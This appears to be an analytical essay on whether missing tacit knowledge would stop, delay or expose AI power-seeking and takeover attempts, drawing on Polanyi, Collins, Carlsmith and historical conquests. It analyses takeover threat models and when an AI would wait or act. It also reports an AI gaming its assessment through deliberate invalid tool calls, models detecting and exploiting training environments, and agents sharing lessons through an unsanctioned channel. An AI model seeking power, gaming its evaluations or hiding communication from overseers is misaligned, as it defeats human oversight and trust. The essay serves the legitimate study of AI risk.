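# Whether missing tacit knowledge would stop AI power-seeking, delay it, or make early attempts clumsy and detectable

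## What tacit knowledge is and why it might matter to an AI seeking power

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down and in some cases cannot. Cooks, surgeons and good party whips all have it. The idea comes from philosophy and the sociology of science. It has lately entered arguments about artificial intelligence because the language models behind today's AI systems learn mostly from text, and so may lack skills that were never written down.

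Some researchers worry about power-seeking by AI systems, meaning efforts to gain or keep influence, resources or freedom of action that the developers did not intend the systems to have. The extreme case is a takeover attempt, in which one or more AI systems try to take control away from humans permanently. Some critics reply that gaining and keeping power takes practical know-how that an AI trained mostly on text would lack. Here, "knowledge gap" means whatever know-how of this kind an AI system lacks. Even if the gap exists, its effect is uncertain. It might stop an AI from gaining power, only delay it, make its first attempts fail in plain view, or lead it to wait.

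### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." The usual example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi had already pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. A rider who tips by an angle α at speed v has to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, but nobody rides by calculating that radius.

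People can teach each other to ride bicycles, but Polanyi argued that this doesn't mean the knowledge can be put fully into words. The teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by trying. He made the same point about medicine, an example closer to the worry about AI. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student who has learned the lists still cannot diagnose anyone until they have practised at the bedside.

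### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi's slogan does not explain why people cannot tell all they know. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) separated three reasons, which have very different consequences for a machine.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but have not told. It is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins put it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what the newcomer needs to hear. Collins's example is a type of gas laser that British laboratories were trying to copy in the 1970s. He visited six of the seven laboratories and found that no scientist had managed it from written sources alone. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain one hidden obstacle in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally leave a heavy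 capacitor on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. A visitor could copy this without understanding it. People only later described the difference in terms of inductance, the tendency of a wire to oppose sudden changes of current.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical know-how that people cannot describe, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle spell this out too, and observes that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by following the formula for balancing. The critique *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this confuses a task with a person's knowledge of how to do it, because we learn nothing about what a human cyclist knows from a robot that can ride. That seems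 a fair objection in the philosophy of knowledge, but it matters much less here, since anyone worried about AI power-seeking wants to know whether a machine can do the task by any method.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, describes the individual in Collins's account as a kind of parasite on the group's knowledge. The rules of a language are the standard example. Another is a master baker's sense of how uneven a loaf can be before customers would call it bad, which depends on the customers as much as on the bread. Collins thinks this is the only kind of tacit knowledge that nobody can make explicit, at least "as far as we can foresee".

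In practice, the three kinds of tacit knowledge are mixed together. They also feel alike to learners, who have to spend time with people who already have the knowledge, whichever kind it is. This makes it easy to mistake knowledge that nobody has explained to them for knowledge that can't be explained.

### Where the skills of power belong

Collins's cases come from science, so sorting political skills by his scheme takes some judgement and gives only rough results. Four skills that any bid for power would seem to need have only a small somatic part, apart from reading faces and controlling one's voice. The somatic part is much larger in laboratory work, which matters for biological weapons.

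| Skill | What an insider could tell a newcomer, but usually has not | What people pick up only by living in the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging whom to trust | Who has broken promises, and who owes whom a favour | Hearing that an assurance is hollow |
| Timing a move | When the budget closes, or which rival is about to leave | Sensing that people will now put up with a change |
| Reading an institution's unwritten rules | Whose approval really counts | Knowing which rules one may break, and how openly |
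| Holding a coalition together | What each partner privately wants | Judging how much strain a partner will take before walking out |

The right-hand column is harder for a machine, and there is some evidence about how it works in the case of trust. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. Although a physics professor had written it and one recipient called it professionally done, they recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further. Some of their reasons were plain facts, such as never having heard of the journal or the author. Others depended on judging the paper's style and knowing which disputes the field considered closed. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another in small closed groups, and that language models have no access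 to those conversations.

Political skill also seems to depend on tacit knowledge. *Tacit knowledge* (2009), a post on the blog Understanding Society, suggests that someone who can handle a formal dinner or a heated argument in a union hall has something more like a rough map than a list of beliefs. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones includes negotiation, sales and management among the skills that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. He adds that such skills may not transfer between settings. A town planner who knows Leeds doesn't necessarily know Bristol, and an AI that had learned to get its way in one ministry might have to start again in another.

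Knowledge that is tacit in people is not necessarily missing from a text-trained AI. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge of their own, meaning rules that no one has stated but that drive what the system does. Language, the standard example of collective tacit knowledge, is also what these models most obviously learned from text. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that the models are fluent and explains that nearly everyone whose writing they learn from writes fluently, but he denies that learning this way amounts to growing up in a society.

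If that explanation is right, the model learns a collective skill when writers use that skill as they write. Grammar clearly qualifies, while persuading a wavering ally over dinner mostly doesn't, although a good deal of politics does happen by email. Hugh-Jones makes the compatible point that a person can absorb the culture of an internet forum just by reading it. So the model probably lacks some tacit knowledge but not all of it, and calling knowledge "tacit" isn't enough to tell which parts are missing.

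### Understanding power and being good at getting it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is the best-known careful statement of the worry about power-seeking, and it already distinguishes these two things. In Carlsmith's definition, a system that makes and carries out plans has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, fairly accurately, what would result from gaining and keeping power over people or the world around them. His rough test is whether the system could match people at answering questions such as "what would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off", and whether it uses the answers in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, fails this test because it models only the board.

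Strategic awareness enters at the first of the argument's six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems that plan, have strategic awareness, and have advanced capabilities.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Building ones that never seek unintended power will be much harder than building ones that do but look attractive anyway.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars in total.
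5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six coming true by 2070 at about 5 per cent and raised the figure to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

Strategic awareness supplies a motive in this argument. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to want money, computing power and not to be switched off, but that reason can affect its behaviour only if its model of the world includes such things. The definition doesn't require the agent to be good at getting them. Carlsmith covers skill separately, under advanced capabilities, and requires only that the system outperform the best humans on *some* set of tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering, hacking, strategy or persuasion. A system could meet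 that standard through engineering and still be very bad at working with committees.

Suppose an AI system correctly works out that it would finish its project sooner with twice the computing power. It drafts an excellent case for the budget meeting. It doesn't know that the head of finance settles these requests by phone the evening before, or that the colleague it has chosen as a sponsor fell out with her last year. The system understands why it wants the computing power but goes about getting it like a newcomer. Many people similarly understand why political office would be useful but couldn't win even a local election.

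So a gap in tacit knowledge doesn't change an AI's motive to seek power. It affects whether the attempts work, which the fourth and fifth premises address. Carlsmith himself says that going from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial", and that acquiring new capabilities may take trial and error at the pace of the real world. A critic can also challenge the first premise by doubting that systems trained on text will become better than people at strategy and persuasion.

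### Four things that could follow

The claim that missing tacit knowledge would stop an AI from gaining power is the most demanding of the four, because it requires that the AI need the knowledge and have no way to get it. An AI that couldn't learn a skill from reading might still learn it by watching people work, by trial and error, or by getting help from humans who have it. It also wouldn't need the skill if it could gain power another way, such as by hacking, just as the robot cyclist doesn't need a human sense of balance. Of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge, only the collective kind looks like a candidate, and even there he expects just that we cannot reach it by small steps from what we know now.

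Missing tacit knowledge could delay an AI much more easily than it could stop one, since the knowledge only has to take time to acquire. Collins and Thorne describe how this could happen with relational knowledge. People eventually write it down, but new unwritten knowledge keeps appearing, so anyone who relies on the written record is always somewhat behind. Collins and Thorne accept that models able to follow speech could in principle pick up more if someone let them into the right conversations, but they think the models would still need an apprenticeship, with exposure in a sensible order. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and thinks he still lacks what a physics training would have given him. Hugh-Jones expects AI to take over fields of expertise one at a time, in a "slow grind". Human apprenticeships may be a poor guide to how long any of this would take a machine.

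Visible failure and waiting depend on what the AI does while the gap is still open. In a later essay Carlsmith treats the decision to seek power as a comparison between the AI's best plan for doing so and the best thing it could do otherwise. In a stripped-down version, let S be the value that the AI puts on succeeding, F the value it puts on failing, and W the value of the alternative, including any chance to try again later. If p is its own estimate of its chance of success, then trying looks worthwhile when

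pS + (1 − p)F > W, or equivalently p > (W − F)/(S − F).

If S = 100, F = 0 and W = 60, the AI will try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the knowledge gap keeps its true chance down to 20 per cent, an AI that knows this will hold back, but one that believes its chance is 70 per cent will try, and it will fail 80 per cent of the time.

An AI will therefore wait only if it knows its limits. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* starts by assuming that the AI judges its own prospects at least decently well, but allows this assumption to be relaxed. A knowledge gap is a reason to relax it, because someone who has never held a coalition together may also be a poor judge of how hard it is. The AI also needs a later chance worth waiting for. If the developers are about to replace the system, W might fall to 10, which would lower the threshold to 10 per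 cent. A system that correctly puts its chance of success at 20 per cent will then try anyway.

An AI will therefore fail visibly only if it acts before it is ready, because it is overconfident or has little to lose, and people notice. A failed attempt that its developers notice and survive can serve as what Carlsmith and others call a warning shot. If nobody notices the attempt, the AI may still learn from it, but its developers will not.

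Several of these outcomes can occur together. An AI delayed by missing tacit knowledge might wait until it is ready, or it might act early and fail visibly. An AI that is stopped for good could also fail visibly many times, or wait for a readiness that never comes. The same AI can't be both stopped and merely delayed in pursuing the same goal, and it can't both hold back from a particular move and fail at it in public. But with many systems in use, some could blunder while others wait, and one system might avoid anything like a takeover attempt and still get caught doing something minor.

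## The case that missing know-how would stop an AI from gaining power

Hardly anyone argues that a lack of tacit knowledge makes AI power-seeking impossible. The closest arguments were mostly made against other things, such as predictions of a sudden leap in machine intelligence, or politicians who govern from textbooks. Together they make a serious case that the knowledge power depends on is scattered among millions of people and mostly unwritten. On this view, nobody can acquire it just by thinking harder. They have to spend time among the people who have it, and those people have no reason to accept a machine that means to displace them.

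### Knowledge that people keep to themselves

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this case in late 2023 in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI. He thinks chess has misled people. A faster computer plays chess better because the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, but most work isn't like that. A student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading another 180, because the extra books mostly repeat what she knows. To learn more, somebody has to try things out, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament.

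Lee writes, "Computing power is fungible; knowledge is not." Knowing French literature does not make an AI better at designing rockets. He therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best for chips, and he doubts that armies and arms makers would teach a rogue AI what they know. He borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because the knowledge it needed was scattered across the economy.

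Lee put the point about trial and error to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI secretly manufacturing microscopic weapons. Bostrom answered that a cleverer designer could pick a structure that tolerates errors, so that the parts click together like Lego. The same reply applies well beyond nanotechnology, because a planner who lacks some knowledge can look for a plan that doesn't need it. Lee responds that any such project would still take a great deal of human labour, and that people won't help unless they understand what they are doing and why. The second claim seems too strong, since most of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge during the Second World War didn't know what they were making.

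Most of the knowledge that Lee describes is relational in Collins's sense, so its owners could pass it on. Lee says that humans have no "special sauce" and that AI may eventually surpass them at almost all cognitive tasks. He also forecasts that AI systems will hold the private knowledge. If the rocket company's AI began to seek power, it would already have the company's knowledge. People would then be relying on the many AI systems that hold such knowledge not to pool it. That depends on whether the systems will cooperate, and has little to do with whether know-how can be learned.

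Hayek's argument has a different weakness here. He was explaining why planners run economies badly, but a government can run an economy badly and still hold power. Soviet planners lacked the knowledge he described, and the Soviet state still lasted nearly seventy years.

### The step from capability to power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on power rather than intelligence, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a more capable AI would not automatically be more powerful, and that people can act to keep its capability from turning into power.

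In this argument, tacit knowledge slows an AI's learning. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn each sector, and perhaps each firm, separately. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. The cars could practise on harder roads only once they were safe enough on easier ones. The same caution would screen out dangerous systems, since nobody will hand important decisions to an AI that has not handled lesser ones well. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before they trust it with anything important.

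This is a good argument that missing know-how would delay an AI from gaining power, but the cars did eventually learn to drive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising, don't claim to know what comes after the advanced AI they describe, and leave military AI out of their analysis. Their screening process also removes the systems that lack practical sense and gives the rest years of practice. By then those systems will have much of the know-how, so only human control could stop them from gaining power.

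### A ceiling on prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't clearly beat trained people at two political skills, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people already perform close to the limit that chance allows. They give little weight to experiments in which the person being persuaded could lose only a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

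Chaos theory offers a mathematical reason why such limits might exist for any mind. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster starts with an error of size ε, and errors grow at rate λ, then after time t the error is roughly εe^(λt). If the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches size E, it is useful until

T = (1/λ) ln(E/ε).

The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Weather behaves roughly this way, and beyond about ten days a detailed simulation does worse than the historical average for the place and date.

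Nobody has shown that politics is chaotic in this strict sense. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can be, but how much that affects a person's decisions is an open question. Even if politics is chaotic, party leaders and generals face the same limit on prediction and have won power anyway, by watching what happens and adjusting. Similarly, a good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after six bounces, but can keep it within reach of the flippers. Adjusting this way takes constant attention and gets harder when rivals are doing it too, but an AI would be no worse placed than anyone else. The limit on prediction therefore counts against stories in which one system foresees everything, but it isn't an example of something that people know and an AI doesn't.

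### Skills that don't fit into books

The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished technical from practical knowledge in his 1947 essay *Rationalism in Politics*. Technical knowledge consists of rules, and people can learn it from a book or a correspondence course. Practical knowledge "can neither be taught nor learned, but only imparted and acquired" (quoted in Falck, *Romanticism in Politics*). It exists only in use, and people can get it only by spending a long time beside someone who is using it. Oakeshott was criticizing the politician who trusts only what can be put into words, whom a summary in Partisan Review (1957) calls "the man of the book". A model trained on text fits that description very well.

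A commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation, argues that any skilled practitioner must know something that is not in the rules, because a rule doesn't include instructions for applying it correctly. Someone could write those instructions down as further rules, but these would need instructions of their own, and so on without end.

That argument is very damaging to the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which programmers built by interviewing experts and coding their answers as rules. Collins explains that these programs failed whenever a case called for the unstated part, such as knowing when to break a rule. Today's models use neural networks, which learn from examples, so no one has to state the rules. Collins says his critique had to change because the new machines go through something much closer to human socialisation. Human apprentices also have to stop the regress of rules somewhere.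 They do it by practising and being corrected, and nothing in the argument shows that only humans can learn this way.

Oakeshott read Machiavelli's *The Prince* as a crib sheet for a new ruler who had not grown up with power. He observed that Machiavelli offered his own services along with the book, to supply what it left out. An AI that had read everything ever written about politics could likewise take on an adviser to supply what it had not learned from reading.

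The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State*, used the Greek word *metis* for practical skill of this kind. His definition, quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, emphasizes responding to surroundings that keep changing. In one of his main examples, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with neat stands of spruce. The first generation grew well, partly because its roots could follow the deep channels left by the old hardwoods. The second generation had shallow roots in compacted soil, and its needles rotted too slowly to feed the ground. The results of three such plantings can take two centuries to appear, so the foresters who made the mistake did not live to see its effects.

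The economist Paul Seabright suspects that readers enjoy such stories too much. *The Aestheticising Vice*, his review of Scott's book, describes winemakers who relied on textbook knowledge, became millionaires and got their wine onto the list at the Tour d'Argent in Paris. He reports that people who hear the story keep expecting it to end badly, though they readily trust textbook knowledge when their children fall ill.

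Scott's evidence also fits badly with the claim that a lack of metis keeps anyone from power. According to the passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), the worst schemes need an authoritarian state to impose them and a society too weak to resist. Officials ruined farms and villages because they lacked the villagers' knowledge, yet they often kept their jobs. Stalin, for example, stayed in power after Soviet collectivisation ended in famine. He knew little about farming but a great deal about committee politics. Scott's cases therefore show that a ruler can do without most practical knowledge, but they leave open whether anyone can do without practical knowledge of politics.

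### Learning a trade by talking about it

Collins comes closest to saying that a machine could not acquire such knowledge, since he holds that people pick up collective tacit knowledge only by living in a society. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, he imagines a miraculous baby who can read from birth and has the entire internet but no family. Ordinary children get a stable picture of the world from a few trusted people who call the same things by the same names every day. This baby would find every possible opinion and have no way to choose among them. Collins adds that being conscious and having a human brain would not help the baby, because the problem is its upbringing.

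Yet Collins also developed the idea that poses the biggest problem for this argument. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in a specialist group's language, gained by long immersion in its conversation, without doing the group's work. He tested it with the "imitation game", in which a judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell which is the real expert. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes the best-known trial, in which judges couldn't tell colour-blind people from people who see colours. The colour-blind people had spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* recounts that Collins, who has never practised physics, could essentially pass as a gravitational-wave physicist.

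Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, argues that a fluent outsider can do more than bluff, and can make practical judgements as good as those of the people who do the work. He thinks large projects would be impossible otherwise. Gary Sanders, for example, managed LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, and then the building of a thirty-metre telescope. A manager in that position has to decide how others will do work that he can't do himself. Collins says that talk alone won't teach anyone to ride a bicycle. That limit matters less for an AI seeking power than for one learning a physical skill, because politics consists largely of talk.

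Collins applies the idea to machines too. If engineers built one that mimicked the human brain well enough, he writes, immersion in conversation alone could socialise it into any human society, even without a body capable of the society's other activities. So by his account, collective tacit knowledge is hard for a machine to acquire but not impossible in principle.

A defender of the strong claim can still make two replies. The first is that colour-blind people start with human brains, while a cat raised in a talkative family never learns to talk. Collins uses this comparison to revise his earlier optimism about computers, which don't inherit brains shaped by the evolution of speech. The comparison is somewhat weaker now that language models converse fluently. The second reply is that the immersion must be in live conversation, which is mostly spoken. However, Collins and Thorne concede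 that emails and text messages count as conversation if the people involved already know each other from meeting face to face.

The better reply is that passing a test of conversation is much easier than winning a contest. The judge in an imitation game asks the candidate questions, but doesn't try to cheat her or turn her friends against her. Managers like Sanders have formal authority, and colleagues who will tell them when they are wrong. An AI secretly gathering power would have neither, at least for that purpose. Interactional expertise shows that outsiders can understand a group's practical knowledge, but nobody has tested whether that understanding would be enough against opponents.

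### Cortés and Pizarro

Historical conquests come closer to a test of whether missing know-how prevents a takeover. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes small groups of outsiders who conquered much larger societies they knew very little about. The governor of Cuba sent Hernán Cortés to Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later Cortés held the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in much the same way in the following decade.

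Kokotajlo, who warns that he is not a historian, doesn't think weapons can explain Cortés's conquest. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered the country if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it, and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He thinks the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, including judging when they could get away with breaking a promise, which outrages people would tolerate, and whom they could win over as allies. These skills are very close to the ones that seemed hardest to learn without growing up in a society, yet on his reading the newcomers used them better than the locals did.

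However, the conquerors were already experienced. Cortés sailed for the Americas in 1506, according to *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, and took part in the conquest of Cuba before he saw Mexico. Pizarro had been in the Americas even longer. He was marooned on a small island off Ecuador during an earlier expedition, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, and by the time he succeeded he could copy what Cortés had done. Kokotajlo agrees that their advantage probably came from experience.

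They also relied on others for the local knowledge they lacked. Cortés at first spoke to the Aztecs through two interpreters: Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya while living among the Maya for years, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and the Aztecs' language. Malintzin soon became his adviser on what people meant as well as what they said. The inhabitants of the capital drove Cortés out in 1520. He retook it the next year after a three-month siege, with thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule. By then smallpox had killed thousands of the defenders. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* records that he afterwards imposed Spanish authority on his allies too.

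Disease can't be the whole explanation, because it gave no such help to Afonso de Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's third example, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time. But by then the Portuguese had spent most of a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast. Other expeditions failed, including that of Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico.

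The conquests are strong evidence against the idea that someone must live in a society for years before taking power over it, since one well-placed interpreter can make up for a lot of missing local knowledge. The conquests are much weaker evidence that an agent could manage without any experience of fighting and intrigue, because all three commanders had plenty. Kokotajlo recognises this, and says that no AI would have practised taking over the world, but that greater intelligence could perhaps substitute for experience. Lee and Oakeshott dispute that suggestion, and the conquests can't settle the question because nobody supposes the conquistadors were more intelligent than the Aztecs.

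### From hard to impossible

Anyone arguing that missing know-how would stop an AI would first have to name a skill that every route to power requires, for machines as well as for humans. Collins recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster, because grandmasters see the board as a whole in a way they can't fully explain. Computers won by searching a few moves further ahead. Dreyfus may well have been right about how grandmasters think, but computers didn't need to think that way to win. Politics has no fixed rules to search through, so this shortcut may not exist there, but a defender of the argument would have to show that there are no other shortcuts.

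Anyone defending this case would then have to rule out every way an AI could get the skill, including copies of the AI sharing what they learn. Human help like that which Malintzin gave Cortés may be the hardest to rule out, because political consultants already sell their judgement to strangers, and some would not know or care that the client was an AI.

All this would have to hold for every system over a long period. If 50 systems made independent attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, because people would presumably react to the early ones, but even a barrier that stopped 98 attempts in 100 would not make success impossible.

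The most promising support for this case may be Collins's remark that a group of fluent talkers could never create a specialist language by themselves, because such a language grows out of the work of people who practise the trade. No one has ever practised taking control away from humanity for good. An AI might learn from people who know how to run a coup, a fraud or a lobbying campaign, but nobody can tell it how to combine such things on that scale. That know-how is missing from text because nobody has it. An AI that needed it would have to learn by trying, which could take a long time and would risk detection.

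## The case that copies, fast iteration and deployment would close the gap

Learning by trying is slow for a person, who has only one career to do it in. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once and share what each one learns with the rest. The system can also practise in simulation, learn how organisations behave by doing ordinary paid work, or get help from people who have the skills it lacks. If these methods work well enough, missing tacit knowledge would only delay an AI that sought power, and perhaps not by much.

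Narayanan and Kapoor traced human power to accumulated knowledge and tools. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts from the same observation and concludes that an AI as clever as a human would get almost nothing from cleverness alone. It would need society's stock of knowledge, including what people learn by copying habits or working next to someone. Although the essay lists weak points in the case for worrying about AI, Grace's best guess is that AI systems would draw on this knowledge more easily than people do, at least if people gave them the same opportunities.

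### Copies that share what they learn

Grace also observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that John von Neumann's arrival did not make it dramatically faster. A single clever AI might likewise add little to an effort of that size. But a developer could run a hundred thousand copies, each with access to what the others had learned. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks that once AI systems can learn on the job as people do, combining the experience of all the copies at work in the economy might set off explosive growth in ability, even with no further progress in algorithms.

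The most thorough way to combine the copies' experience is to keep training the model on it. A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and every copy runs on the same weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor does this with Composer, a model that writes code. Cursor gives users the current version and records their reactions, such as whether they keep an edit or complain about it. It turns these reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights to make well-received behaviour more likely, then tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, edits by the new version stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

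Those gains are small, but nobody had to write down what makes a programmer keep an edit. Cursor can collect unwritten knowledge from many people and give it to every copy of Composer. For a while, the same method also taught Composer to get round its own assessment. Cursor at first threw out cases in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this spared it a bad score. Jackson and colleagues noticed and corrected the problem.

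Developers can also let copies share text without changing the weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes files that several AI agents can read and write at the same time. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces "dreaming", a process that searches many agents' past sessions for recurring mistakes and successful methods, then reorganises the memory accordingly. The Japanese company Rakuten reports 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors with the memory system. The legal AI company Harvey reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests of dreaming. Both figures come from customers in product announcements, so they probably show the technology at its best.

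In an experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents worked through 50 questions each while sharing their successful attempts and the rules they had drawn from them. They reached a success rate of 62 per cent, which took a single agent 500 questions. Sharing didn't reduce the total amount of trial and error, but it let ten agents do it at the same time. In the experiments for *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), sharing helped most when an agent had no relevant experience with its own user, and a bigger pool of memories did not always help. This fits the earlier worry about the town planner who knows Leeds but not Bristol.

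Patel doubts that notes alone can pass on a skill. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a queue of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each tries to play it once and writes down advice for the next, but nobody will play well at the first attempt, however long the queue is.

Tests of AI systems give this doubt some support. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave models series of related problems, such as 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. They compared each system's average score with experience of the earlier problems, r₁, and without it, r₀, and divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

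gain = (r₁ − r₀)/(r_max − r₀).

Gain here is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with experience, so a rise from 40 to 55 out of 100 is a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent. The best system gained 25.4 per cent simply by keeping the whole history available. Systems with specially designed memories generally did worse. Many systems kept relying on a wrong early assumption even after feedback showed their answers were wrong, which would be a serious fault in politics, where alliances shift.

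More capable models have come out since then. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested models with fixed weights on chains of professional assignments, and the best system passed 47.7 per cent of the levels. That score reflects existing ability as well as learning, but feedback and a second attempt added only about 5 percentage points for the typical system. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), when a model repeatedly condenses its notes, they help at first but eventually leave it worse off than it would be with no memory.

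Much of what a political newcomer lacks could be written in a note, unlike the physical skill of playing the saxophone. An agent that hears that the head of finance has fallen out with a colleague can write it down for every other agent in the organization. Shared notes suit this relational knowledge very well, because the newcomer lacks it only for want of being told. Sensing how much strain an ally will tolerate is more like playing the saxophone, and a model would probably have to learn it through changes to its weights. Patel warns that merging what separately trained copies have learned may be technically harder than updating one copy, though he expects developers to manage it eventually.

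Developers also control most of the channels through which copies share lessons. Anthropic logs which agent wrote each memory and lets developers undo changes, so agents that used this system to share lessons about gaining unintended power would leave a record. Lessons stored in weights are much harder for people to read than written notes. Agents may also find their own channels, as some did with an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

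### Practice against simulated people

Software can practise very quickly when it has something accurate to practise on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. David Hugh-Jones points out in Wyclif's Dust that this rewards correct answers even if no one has ever written them down. So in principle, reinforcement learning can teach skills that no text contains. But tasks with a clear right answer are much scarcer than text, and more expensive to make.

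Coding suits this method because a simulated computer behaves almost exactly like a real one. The person using the computer is much harder to simulate, and Jackson and colleagues say that models standing in for users unavoidably introduce errors.

A developer might train an AI to win budget disputes by having a language model play the head of finance. The AI could hold a million of these conversations in the time a human negotiator takes to prepare for one. It would probably improve at general negotiating skills, such as finding out what the other side needs before making an offer. But it would never discover that the real head of finance settles requests by phone the evening before the meeting, because whoever built the simulation didn't know that. It might also pick up habits that work only on the simulation, such as asking three times because the simulated head of finance always gives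 way after the third polite request.

Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to get a better score. An AI that did this with simulated politicians might become excellent at beating the simulation without learning much about real politics.

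The AI researchers Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed are even more pessimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator and every approximation of it needs continual updating. This objection is weaker if data from real interactions keeps correcting the simulation. A developer with records of a million real negotiations could build a much better AI head of finance than one with only books about negotiating.

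### Paid work as an apprenticeship

Deployment would supply those records, along with something like the apprenticeship that Collins and Thorne think a model would need. Employers have reason to provide both, because an assistant that understands the office is more useful. An AI that prepares a firm's contract negotiations sees which terms suppliers accepted. One that manages projects learns whose promises are unreliable, and one that advises a minister learns which sensible proposals are never adopted. The AI doesn't have to deceive anyone to learn these things, and when it makes a mistake, somebody tells it what it should have done.

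Feedback on such work comes more slowly than feedback on code. Composer's users usually react within an hour of seeing an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect reactions to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

A firm's managers can decide whether the lessons leave the firm. Lee expected companies to guard their private knowledge. Patel predicts that AI developers will subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from those who refuse. If he is right, many firms will share the knowledge Lee expected them to guard. But Patel also expects AI systems with different experience to become less alike, which is closer to what Lee expected.

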